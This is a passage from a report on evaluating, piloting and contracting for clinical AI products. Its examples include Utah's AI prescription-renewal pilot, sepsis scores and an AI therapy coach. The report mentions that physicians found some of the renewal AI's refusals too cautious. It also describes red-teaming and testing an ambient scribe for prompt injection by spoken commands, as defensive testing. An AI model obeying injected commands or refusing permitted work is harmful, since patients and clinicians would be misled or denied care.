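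A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. Counting approval by either physician raised the agreement rate to 97%. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in dispute.

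Still, the second physicians usually sided with the AI, so some of the original disagreement was probably ordinary variation between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. So it would make little sense to demand 100% agreement from software. But even 97% would be below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, whose software handles a narrower range of medicines.

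About three months after launch, the state reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk as no more than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed. An outside team tested the system by attacking it and found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, and it remained there in October, according to Origo. The agreement's initial term ended that month, and the state had said that any continuation would require a decision.

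### What agreement with a physician leaves out

Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient doesn't mention that her kidneys are failing because she hasn't seen the blood test that shows it. The AI recommends renewing a medicine that could now harm her, and the physician, reading the same answers, agrees with the mistaken recommendation.

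Access to the patient's health record would help with such cases. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require it. The memo compared the advantages of access with the information prescribers nationwide routinely have when renewing medicines. This comparison is fair because doctors often approve refills without seeing the patient. The state's slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

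How often physicians agree with the AI also depends on how carefully they review each case, so a hospital should ask them to decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

A correct renewal can also leave the patient worse off if it replaces a visit to a physician. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checks on other health problems. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes her concern that automatic renewals could remove that reason for a visit. Utah limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, so the number of missed checks depends on that limit.

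Agreement also doesn't measure whether patients benefit. When the state announced the pilot, it planned to track whether patients got refills on time and kept taking their medicines, along with safety and cost (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Three months in, officials at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotes about benefits, such as round-the-clock service and support in several languages, and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

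### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of its decisions. The chance of seeing no serious error in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the error rate:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases with no serious error

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below applies each limit to an agent that handles 500 renewals a day.

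| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit | Serious errors a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 6 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

These are the worst rates that the results can't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. But a hospital that lets an agent act alone after 250 clean cases accepts that the agent might make six serious errors a day. If reviewers find one serious error among the 250, the upper limit rises to about 1.9%.

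The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they don't, the limit becomes

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (number of cases × catch rate)

In the patient-message experiment, physicians caught only a third of the planted errors. At that catch rate, finding no errors in 250 cases would be consistent with an error rate as high as 3.6%, and finding none in 1,250 cases with a rate as high as 0.72%. Excluding a rate above 0.1% would take 9,000 cases, compared with 3,000 if reviewers caught every error. Improving the review step may therefore strengthen the evidence with fewer resources than reviewing thousands of extra cases.

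Utah's change to medication groups makes the comparison fairer, but each group still advances after 250 prescriptions, which is only enough to rule out an error rate above 1.2% for that group. That may be good enough for vitamin D, but an error with blood thinners can cause a fatal bleed, so a hospital should require many more cases or keep physician approval for those drugs.

Doctronic's first two phases would together produce 1,250 reviewed patients, but the 0.24% limit holds for the combined total only if the software, the medicines and the kind of patients stay much the same throughout, so the count restarts with each new version of the model.

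The final stage, in which reviewers check 5% of renewals, can detect a sudden rise in errors but often misses rare ones. At 500 renewals a day, an agent handles about 15,000 a month, of which reviewers would check 750. If 0.1% of renewals contain a serious error, there are about 15 such errors a month, and even perfect reviewers would find none in almost half of the monthly samples. If the error rate jumped to 1%, a monthly sample would contain seven or eight on average.

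A percentage alone also works badly for a small service. Under a 5% rule, a hospital would review only ten cases a month from an agent that handles 200 renewals. The hospital should also set a minimum number of cases to review, and investigate every complaint and pharmacist query, since these can reveal errors outside the sample.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. A patient who keeps renewing a prescription without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

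The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. They could also change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board, which is advisory, to examine the agreement rates and escalations as the data came in.

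The state's reply is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, provided the physicians' review catches errors. It is a weaker response to the board's worry about what happens once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, and it does not justify leaving the board out before launch. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the board to support strong safeguards and physician oversight.

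The state later set up a working group with the board. It also took two medicines, butalbital and flecainide, off Doctronic's list. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. These improvements suggest that consulting the board earlier would have been worthwhile.

### How the scope can widen

Mello warned in her commentary of "scope creep". Once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to make large changes that get less scrutiny than the original product did. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she thought the pilot deserved serious analysis rather than dismissal, but wanted someone to be "firmly holding the reins".

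Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hopes to add medicines to its pilot once the system has proved safe, possibly including injectable drugs for diabetes. His co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said that the company could also "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its refusals too cautious. The state, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

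Tuning is the change a hospital could most easily overlook. The list of medicines stays the same, but the agent now approves requests it used to send to a physician. Those borderline requests are probably riskier than the ones it approved before. The earlier agreement rate provides little evidence about them, so they should go through the first stage again even if everything else stays in the second.

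A hospital's conditions can require that affected cases return to review before action whenever the hospital adds a medicine or patient group, the model version changes, or the threshold for escalation is loosened. For a minor software fix, a short set of test cases may be enough, but someone other than the vendor should decide whether the fix is minor.

Utah's program began with prescription renewals and within a year had approved first-time prescriptions for acne and AI-designed exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems. The state also asked the medical board, in its slides, to help assess about 40 more proposals. Adding pilots differs from reducing review within one, because each pilot has its own published agreement and stages. In October the state also signed agreements under which University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health will test AI tools and report their findings, with oversight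 from outside evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### What imaging can add

The evidence on reducing review is better in radiology than in Utah, because researchers have followed patients to see which cancers the readers missed. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, which was most of them, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

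The useful measure is the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which was no higher with AI. With about 53,000 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates runs from roughly 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial can rule out a large increase but not a small one.

Pilots of AI prescription renewal need to measure patient outcomes. A health system could randomly assign renewal requests to the AI or to physicians, then compare how many patients in each group had a dangerous drug interaction, stopped their medicine or went to the emergency department over the next three months. Serious harm would probably be rare, so the comparison would need many thousands of patients, but it would show whether patients fared worse with the AI, which rates of agreement between the AI and physicians can't.

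Screening for diabetic eye disease has gone further and removed the specialist from individual readings. In the 900-person trial mentioned earlier, the software exceeded the minimums researchers had set in advance, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. An independent reading center supplied the correct answers, so the software was not judged against doctors who had already seen its results. The FDA authorized the product in 2018.

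That software still misses about one in eight people with the disease. This is easier to accept than a similar miss by a renewal agent, because diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly and the patient should have another scan within a year. Many people with diabetes also skip eye examinations, so without the software they may not be screened at all.

The case for letting software report normal chest X-rays alone is weaker. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial product on previously reported X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It recognized 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had identified about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, so by this measure the software was much more cautious.

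But the software's confidence was high enough to clear only 120 of the 429 normal films. Including its ten mistakes, it would have reported 130 films as normal without a radiologist, and one in 13 of those was abnormal. How serious the mistakes were depends on what the ten films showed, since missing a small tumor matters much more than missing an old healed rib fracture. The hospital would have reduced its chest X-ray reading by only about 8% while giving up the only check on the cleared films. A hospital should therefore want results from live use, with follow-up of the patients whose films the software cleared.

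### Oversight of 350,000 coaching conversations

Some products can't begin with a person approving every output. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach between sessions. If a clinician had to approve each reply, someone anxious at midnight would wait until morning. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months with three layers of checks.

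The first layer is design and testing before release. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which bar it from diagnosing, recommending medicines or handling a crisis. The team then tested it on simulated clients, including one who asked for help with anxiety and only gradually revealed that he was taking extra doses of his medicine. Therapists tried the coach next, and the company ran a pilot with clients before releasing it widely.

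During each conversation, a separate AI model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again.

In the third layer, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as safety and empathy, and clinicians read a selection. They prioritize safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged ones.

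Reading many conversations helped the clinicians find two faults. The safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in their quarrels with other people. The team found that the coach's long memory of earlier conversation was part of the cause, so they shortened the memory.

Clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations the software flagged as lower quality as in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues do not say what share of conversations the software flagged, so most of the problems could still be in unflagged ones. At that ratio, the flagged conversations would contain only 17% of all problems if the software flagged 5% of conversations, and half if it flagged 20%.

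They argue that reviewing everything may be less safe because people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. This is a good reason to doubt full review, but the company did not compare its system with full review or measure how often clients were harmed. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and the other collaborates with it on research. A clinic considering a product like this should ask how many randomly sampled conversations clinicians read and how many serious problems they found, then apply the rule of three to that sample instead of to all 350,000 conversations.

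## Testing a product and its vendor before purchase

A staged release limits the harm a bad product can do, but it is an expensive way to learn that the product never suited the hospital. Testing before purchase costs less, and the hospital can still walk away. The steps go in this order:

1. State the clinical problem and measure how things stand without AI.
2. Read the vendor's evidence.
3. Check the product's regulatory status and the vendor's data handling, subcontractors and finances.
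4. Test the product on the hospital's own past records.
5. Run it silently on live data.
6. Decide, using limits written down before the results come in.

### The Health Sector Coordinating Council's procedure

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026) covers most of these steps. The Council is a coalition of private organizations that advises the US government on threats to health care. Its cybersecurity group wrote the guide, so much of it concerns data and security. The guide divides a product's life into seven phases.

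| Phase | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| 0. Justification | Defines the problem, considers solutions without AI and assigns a risk level |
| 1. Vendor evaluation | Asks about training data, bias, security and suppliers, and calls existing customers |
| 2. Contract | Negotiates terms on data use, updates, performance and incidents |
| 3. Implementation | Tests the product in a copy of its own systems, trains staff and rolls it out gradually |
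| 4. Monitoring | Tracks performance, bias and vendor updates |
| 5. Incident response | Contains failures and restores a safe version |
| 6. End of life | Replaces the product and has the vendor destroy the hospital's data |

The Council schedules testing in the hospital's own systems for Phase 3, after the hospital has signed the contract. A hospital that gets poor results then may still owe several years of fees. Hospitals should test the product earlier, under a short evaluation agreement, or sign a contract that binds them only if the product passes. Amoei and colleagues likewise want buyers to secure the right to test a product silently, and to make the purchase conditional on access to its logs and a signed account of how it fails.

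A product's risk level determines how much checking it needs. On the Council's scale, staff score a use from 0 to 3 on each of five factors: patient safety, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and the risk of bias. A total of 0 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 15 critical. A sepsis prediction tool might get 3, 2, 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 10, which is high risk. Any product that takes clinical actions without human approval is critical whatever its total, so a prescription-renewal agent would become critical once physicians stopped approving each renewal in advance.

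For every product, the Council wants a list of intended and prohibited uses, a security and privacy review, and plans for human oversight and software downtime. Medium-risk products also need a validation plan. High-risk products need formal evaluation results for the intended use, a bias assessment and a tested fallback. For critical products, the hospital should write a clinical safety case (a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough) and consider independent validation.

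These checks also apply to AI functions added to software the hospital already owns. Under the Council's sample policy, staff keep such functions switched off until a governance committee has reviewed them.

### The problem and the baseline

The Council's form for proposing a product has spaces for a baseline measure, a target and a timeframe. Suppose a hospital wants a sepsis score because patients wait too long for antibiotics. Staff might find that the median wait is three hours from the first abnormal vital signs, and aim for two hours within a year.

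They should also time each part of the delay. If nurses recognize the problem after 30 minutes but the drug takes another two and a half hours to reach the patient, an alert can do little about most of the wait. Keeping antibiotics on the ward might help more. If recognition takes most of the three hours, the case for a sepsis score is much stronger.

### Reading the vendor's evidence

A buyer can ask the vendor for three documents, the first of which is a model card. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centers, recommends requiring the card before the hospital begins its own evaluation. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, has standardized it as a kind of nutrition label.

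| Document | What it should contain | What the buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended use, training data, known limits and results by patient group | Whether the hospital's patients and planned use match the card |
| Validation report | Where, when and on whom the vendor tested the product, with the cut-off and margins of error | Who ran the test, and whether the same hospitals supplied the training data |
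| Change log | The date of each version, what changed and what the vendor retested | Whether the reported results belong to the version on sale |

If the card has no results for older patients or for different ethnic groups, and the vendor can't supply them, the vendor probably hasn't measured how the product performs in those groups. To check the validation report, the buyer can use TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist of what researchers should disclose about a prediction model.

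A very low published error rate deserves particular suspicion. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. The settlement didn't establish the true error rate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. But the company agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures when it used them in marketing.

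The case suggests several questions to ask about any such figure:

- **What counts as an error?** A rate of "severe" inventions leaves out lesser inventions, and may leave out omissions altogether.
- **One error per what?** If the rate is one per 100,000 sentences and a summary has 20 sentences, one summary in 5,000 contains a severe error. A hospital producing 500 summaries a day would get one every ten days.
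- **How many outputs did someone check?** By the rule of three, a vendor would need about 300,000 outputs without a severe error to rule out a rate above one in 100,000.
- **Who checked them, and against what?** A reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell that it left out an allergy. If another AI model did the checking, the buyer also needs to know how many errors that model misses.
- **Had anyone corrected the outputs first?** A rate measured after clinicians have edited the text describes the software and the clinicians together.

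### Federal disclosure rules

American hospitals are losing a federal rule that helped them get some of this information. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software, which hospitals need for certain Medicare programs, has had to show 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "source attributes" include the tool's known risks, its performance and its developer's plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the developer, the funding source, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The rule has also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

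A new rule, HTI-5, removes both duties on December 28, 2026. The federal health IT office, now called ONC, justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and nondiscrimination rules.

The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Most public comments on the change also opposed it, and some pointed out that the real readers of model cards were the hospital staff who choose and oversee products. This is the better argument, because if nurses don't open a model card during a shift, that is a reason to keep it off their screens, but a purchasing committee still needs it, if only a few times, before any nurse sees the product.

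The information may still be available after December, since vendors that have already compiled it can keep supplying it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may also have continuing duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. A hospital can use the 31 items as a request list and write them into the purchase agreement. It probably won't get a discount for the extra work, because ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than lower their prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

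These rules could change again soon. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC has started work on another rule, HTI-6.

### Checking the company

The Health Sector Coordinating Council provides 69 questions for vendors. A hospital's security and legal staff already ask many of these about other software, but some matter more for AI.

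**Regulatory status.** If the FDA has cleared the product, the buyer should compare the cleared use with the planned one. A chest X-ray tool cleared to reorder a radiologist's queue is not cleared to report normal films on its own. The Council warns that a regulator's approval doesn't mean the hospital has dealt with the risk.

American privacy law requires a business associate agreement before a vendor handles patients' information for a hospital. The buyer should ask where the vendor stores the data, how long it keeps the text that staff type in, and whether it trains models on any of this data. If the vendor claims to remove patients' identities first, it should explain how it checks that the removal worked.

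**Subcontractors.** A note drafter may send each conversation to a language model run by another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The vendor should name every such company and have a privacy agreement with each one that receives patient data. These suppliers also affect reliability, because a model's maker can retire it on its own schedule, which may force the vendor to switch models in a hurry.

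**Finances and incentives.** A young company may run out of money before the contract ends, so the hospital should ask about its finances and what would happen to the service if it closed. It should also ask how the vendor gets paid. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, vendors earn part of their fee from the savings on denied requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. A buyer would want to know about both the payment terms and this gap, though the gap doesn't prove that the terms influenced the software.

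The hospital should also call existing customers, preferably including one that stopped using the product. It should ask the vendor for its record of past failures, including model recalls, cases of bias, and security breaches.

### What local validation can settle

Local validation usually starts with old records. Staff run the product on patients whose outcomes they already know and compare its outputs with what happened. The number of patients they need depends mostly on how precisely they want to know the sensitivity:

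cases needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of five percentage points, the hospital needs 139 patients who have the condition. If 2% of patients have it, finding that many requires the records of about 7,000 patients. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples that number to about 28,000.

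Staff can avoid reading all 7,000 charts by using test results and diagnosis codes to find the 139 patients with the condition, then adding a random sample of 500 without it. The first group gives the sensitivity, and the second gives the specificity to within about 2.6 percentage points if it is near 90%. Staff must then calculate the positive predictive value using the hospital's actual prevalence of 2%, because more than a fifth of the combined sample has the condition.

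A test of this size can show whether the product works about as well as the vendor claims, which cut-off to use and roughly how many alerts it will produce. It can also reveal that the software misreads the hospital's data, for instance because two laboratories report the same test in different units. It is less precise for small groups of patients. If a tenth of the 139 belong to one ethnic group, the margin of error for that group is about plus or minus 16 percentage points.

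Detecting rare harms also requires large samples. Amoei and colleagues calculate that if a serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs around 1,000 cases to expect ten examples. They consider ten enough to detect the problem but too few to measure its rate precisely. Testing on old records also can't show whether nurses would respond to the alerts or whether patients would be better off.

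### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American health systems adopted a sepsis score from Epic, a large supplier of health records, before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. Epic's reported AUC was 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring*. The AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

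In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 admissions to Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of admissions but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair objection to the Michigan result, but it also means that a hospital couldn't predict the model's performance from Epic's own figures without local work.

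Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data first.

Later studies of the Epic model gave conflicting results. Cull and colleagues (2023) found 86% sensitivity and 81% specificity at another health system, using a cut-off one point lower than the Michigan team's. In the Michigan study, the model had caught a third of sepsis patients. Differences in patients, cut-offs and the definition of sepsis could all have contributed to the gap.

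In Kamran and colleagues' (2024) study of Michigan admissions from 2018 to 2020, the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and treatment, and the software can use those orders as clues. A score that rises after she has acted looks accurate in a study but doesn't help her. The admissions in this study predate the rebuilt version, so a buyer considering that version should ask for its results, counting only alerts that came before staff suspected sepsis.

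### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the product runs on live data but the treating clinicians don't see its outputs. Staff record each output and the time it appeared, then establish afterward which patients had the condition. This can reveal problems that a test on old records would miss. For example, a finished chart may list a blood pressure reading at the time the nurse took it, even though she didn't enter it until an hour later. A test on that chart could give the software the reading an hour before it would be available in live use.

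A silent trial also shows how many alerts each ward would get per shift and how many would arrive before staff had acted. A hospital with 500 admissions a week, 2% of them with sepsis, would see about 140 cases in 14 weeks. The vendor should not change the model during the trial, or the results will come from two different versions.

Before a silent trial, the hospital has to decide who may look at the hidden scores. An analyst watching them live could see that an untreated patient was probably deteriorating, and it would be wrong to say nothing. The hospital can leave the scores unread until patients go home, or name a clinician to check the most extreme ones. The second option protects patients better but makes the trial less silent, because some scores can then affect care.

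Other products need a different kind of trial. A message drafter can write replies that nobody sends, and reviewers can compare them with the patient's record and the clinician's own reply. A renewal agent can process requests that physicians are deciding independently. For any product built on a language model, *Evaluation and Monitoring* also recommends red-teaming, in which experts try to make the product produce something harmful. For example, they might ask a harmless-sounding question that leads it to reveal another patient's details.

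The Health Sector Coordinating Council adds the risk of prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text or speech that a model processes. To test an ambient scribe for this, someone could speak a command during a mock visit and check whether the command appears in the note or changes the note. Testers should also confirm that an agent can open and alter only the records it needs. The Council compares an agent with too much access to a hospital employee whose account an attacker has taken over.

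A silent trial cannot measure automation bias, because clinicians don't see the outputs. A product that passes still needs the planted-error tests and staged release already described.

### Deciding

Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80% and no more than six false alarms for each real case. If the product catches 126 of 140 patients with sepsis, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 94%, so it meets the sensitivity requirement. If it catches 36 of 40, the sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. Amoei and colleagues recommend that a hospital with an inconclusive result on their test of shared errors examine more cases or restrict how it uses the product, which makes sense for sensitivity too.

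The Council's form allows the committee to approve the product, approve it with conditions, permit only a pilot, reject it or wait for more information. A pilot is reasonable when the hospital is unsure how staff will use a product, but not when the product has failed an accuracy test, because patients in the pilot would be relying on software that the hospital already knows is inadequate.

### What small hospitals can do

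In September 2025, the Joint Commission and CHAI published guidance on AI. It covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, bias assessment and staff training. The two organizations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. Many hospitals use Joint Commission accreditation to qualify for Medicare and Medicaid payments. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of accreditation but might be moving in that direction.

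Cohen thinks the recommendations are good but that many hospitals probably couldn't afford to follow them properly. Hospitals would need committees from several disciplines and would have to constantly measure accuracy, harm and bias. Small hospitals might have to give up AI, even though places with few specialists could gain the most from it. He also finds it unfair that companies could train models on data from patients across the country when many of those patients would never benefit from those models.

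One reply is that hospitals can match the work to the risk. The Council asks small and rural hospitals to start with a basic set of questions, and a scheduling tool needs little more than that. This helps less with a sepsis score, which is at least as dangerous in a small hospital as in a large one.

A small test can still detect a large failure. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and a 2% sepsis rate has about 40 cases, which is too few to distinguish 85% sensitivity from 90%. But if the product caught only 13 of the 40, roughly the sensitivity Wong and colleagues found, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 20% to 48%, so the hospital could confidently reject a claim of 80% sensitivity after reading 40 charts.

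Hospitals can also share the work. Four hospitals of that size would together have 160 cases from a single year, enough for the five-point margin. They should use the same definition of sepsis and report results both separately and together, because a faulty data connection at one hospital could be hard to see in the combined results. They could put their results in a shared registry that lists the product version, the cut-off and the kind of hospital, so that the next buyer doesn't have to start again. Cohen similarly argues that it is wasteful for many hospitals to evaluate the same product without sharing what they learn.

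Outside laboratories could test products for all buyers. The Biden administration proposed private "assurance labs" that would check products against agreed standards. According to Cohen, the Trump administration accepts that there is a problem but dislikes this solution and hasn't fully explained what it would do instead. A laboratory could test a product on far more patients than a small hospital has, but it couldn't check that hospital's data connections or staffing. A buyer should also ask whether the vendor paid for the test.

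A small hospital can therefore rely on other people's results for most of the accuracy testing, and spend its own time on a chart review and a few weeks of silent running. If it can't do even these two checks and nobody has tested a high-risk product at a similar hospital, it should wait until someone has.

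## Writing performance guarantees and service levels into the contract

Testing shows a hospital how a product performed on its own patients at the time. If the product gets worse later, the contract determines whether the vendor must repair it, give a discount, let the hospital end the contract, or do nothing.

### Availability, accuracy and results

A vendor can promise that its service will be available, that its output will be accurate, or that using it will achieve what the hospital bought it for. For a sepsis score, it might promise that the software will run 99.9% of the time, that it will flag 90% of patients with sepsis, or that the median wait for antibiotics will fall from three hours to two. A vendor can keep one of these promises and break another. The software could run all month and still miss half of the sepsis patients, or it could flag 90% of them while the wait stays at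 three hours because the pharmacy is slow.

Availability is the easiest to promise, because server logs record it and the vendor controls most of what affects it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes sample contract language with a 99.9% uptime guarantee, measured monthly, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. It suggests a 5% fee credit for every 0.1-point shortfall. A six-hour outage would lower uptime to 99.2% and earn the hospital a 35% credit.

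Hospitals should define "available" by whether current results reach the ward. If the laboratory feed fails, a sepsis score may keep running on yesterday's results, and an ordinary uptime clause would count that as available. The vendor may not have caused the failure, but its software can detect old data and warn the nurses. The clause should also limit scheduled maintenance, which the Council's version excludes from the availability calculation. It needs separate deadlines for responding to a fault and for fixing it, since an engineer can return a call within an hour but take a week to find the problem.

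The Council's sample clause on accuracy leaves blanks for the accuracy figure and the method of measuring it, and provides no credit if the vendor misses that figure. A hospital that filled in the blanks and changed nothing else would get 35% off for the six-hour outage, which nurses would notice, but no automatic credit for a month in which the score missed half of the sepsis patients with no obvious sign of failure.

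### What vendors offer now

Hospitals and vendors usually keep their contracts confidential, and studies of signed contracts for clinical AI are hard to find. Most published material is advice from law firms, which see these contracts but rarely publish data about them. A few vendors also post their standard terms, which a hospital may be able to negotiate.

Even a scanner's uptime guarantee can be narrower than it sounds. In its July 2026 equipment service terms, Philips (2026) gave no warranty of uptime or response time unless the hospital's quotation included a separate guarantee. The only remedy under that guarantee was extra time on the service agreement, and only hospitals that had met all their own obligations could receive it. Under the previous year's terms, a hospital lost any uptime guarantee if it let its equipment go offline, even temporarily, or didn't install updates (Philips,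 2025).

Companies that host electronic health records generally commit to availability, support times and software that works as documented, but not to correct diagnoses or faster treatment.

Philips' *Schedule 16 AI Manager* (2026) covers a platform that connects a hospital's image archive to AI products from other companies. Philips aimed to respond to 95% of the most serious faults within an hour, day or night. It warranted for 90 days that the platform would work materially as documented. Beyond that warranty, the hospital used the platform "as is". If Philips couldn't repair a covered fault, the hospital could leave but would get no refund for the rest of its term. Philips gave no warranty on the AI products, whose makers may offer their own. If a hospital signed nothing for five days after getting access, it counted as having accepted the platform, so its staff would have to finish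 any acceptance test before then.

AI vendors across industries seem to promise less than other software companies. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack reports figures from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Only 17% of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software in general. Mack doesn't give the number or dates of the AI contracts, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist*, which draws on the law firm's work for health care institutions, reports that most AI vendors explicitly disclaim any warranty that the output is accurate.

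A disclaimer elsewhere in the contract can also cancel a guarantee. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance on ambient scribes, reports that Ontario advises caution when a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because health care is usually high-risk.

A vendor's sales claims may not be binding. Under Philips' platform terms, customers could not rely on anything the company had said or written about future features. By contrast, a model AI addendum published in Business Law Today (2024), which is not specific to health care, gives the buyer remedies if the system doesn't perform as the vendor promised, even if the promise was informal. A hospital is safer if the contract includes any claim that persuaded it to buy.

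### Why vendors resist accuracy guarantees

A vendor can guarantee a performance rate, and it has probably quoted one in its sales material. According to Mack, vendors argue that a rigid warranty is hard to enforce because AI output is probabilistic, which is a good reason not to guarantee every output.

A better reason is that the product's performance depends on the buyer's data. If the hospital's laboratory changes the units it uses to report a test, the score may start missing patients even though the vendor has changed nothing. The vendor also can't know how its product will perform on records it has never seen. The parties can deal with this by basing the guarantee on the hospital's own silent trial. If the product caught 126 of 140 patients (90%) in the trial, the confidence interval starts at 84%, so the vendor may worry that the result was lucky and could reasonably ask to guarantee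 a slightly lower figure.

Morgan Lewis, another law firm, recommends dividing liability by cause, such as a design defect in the model, a mistake in connecting it to the record system, or poor data from the hospital. The same division can determine who must fix a drop in accuracy, if both sides have the logs to find the cause.

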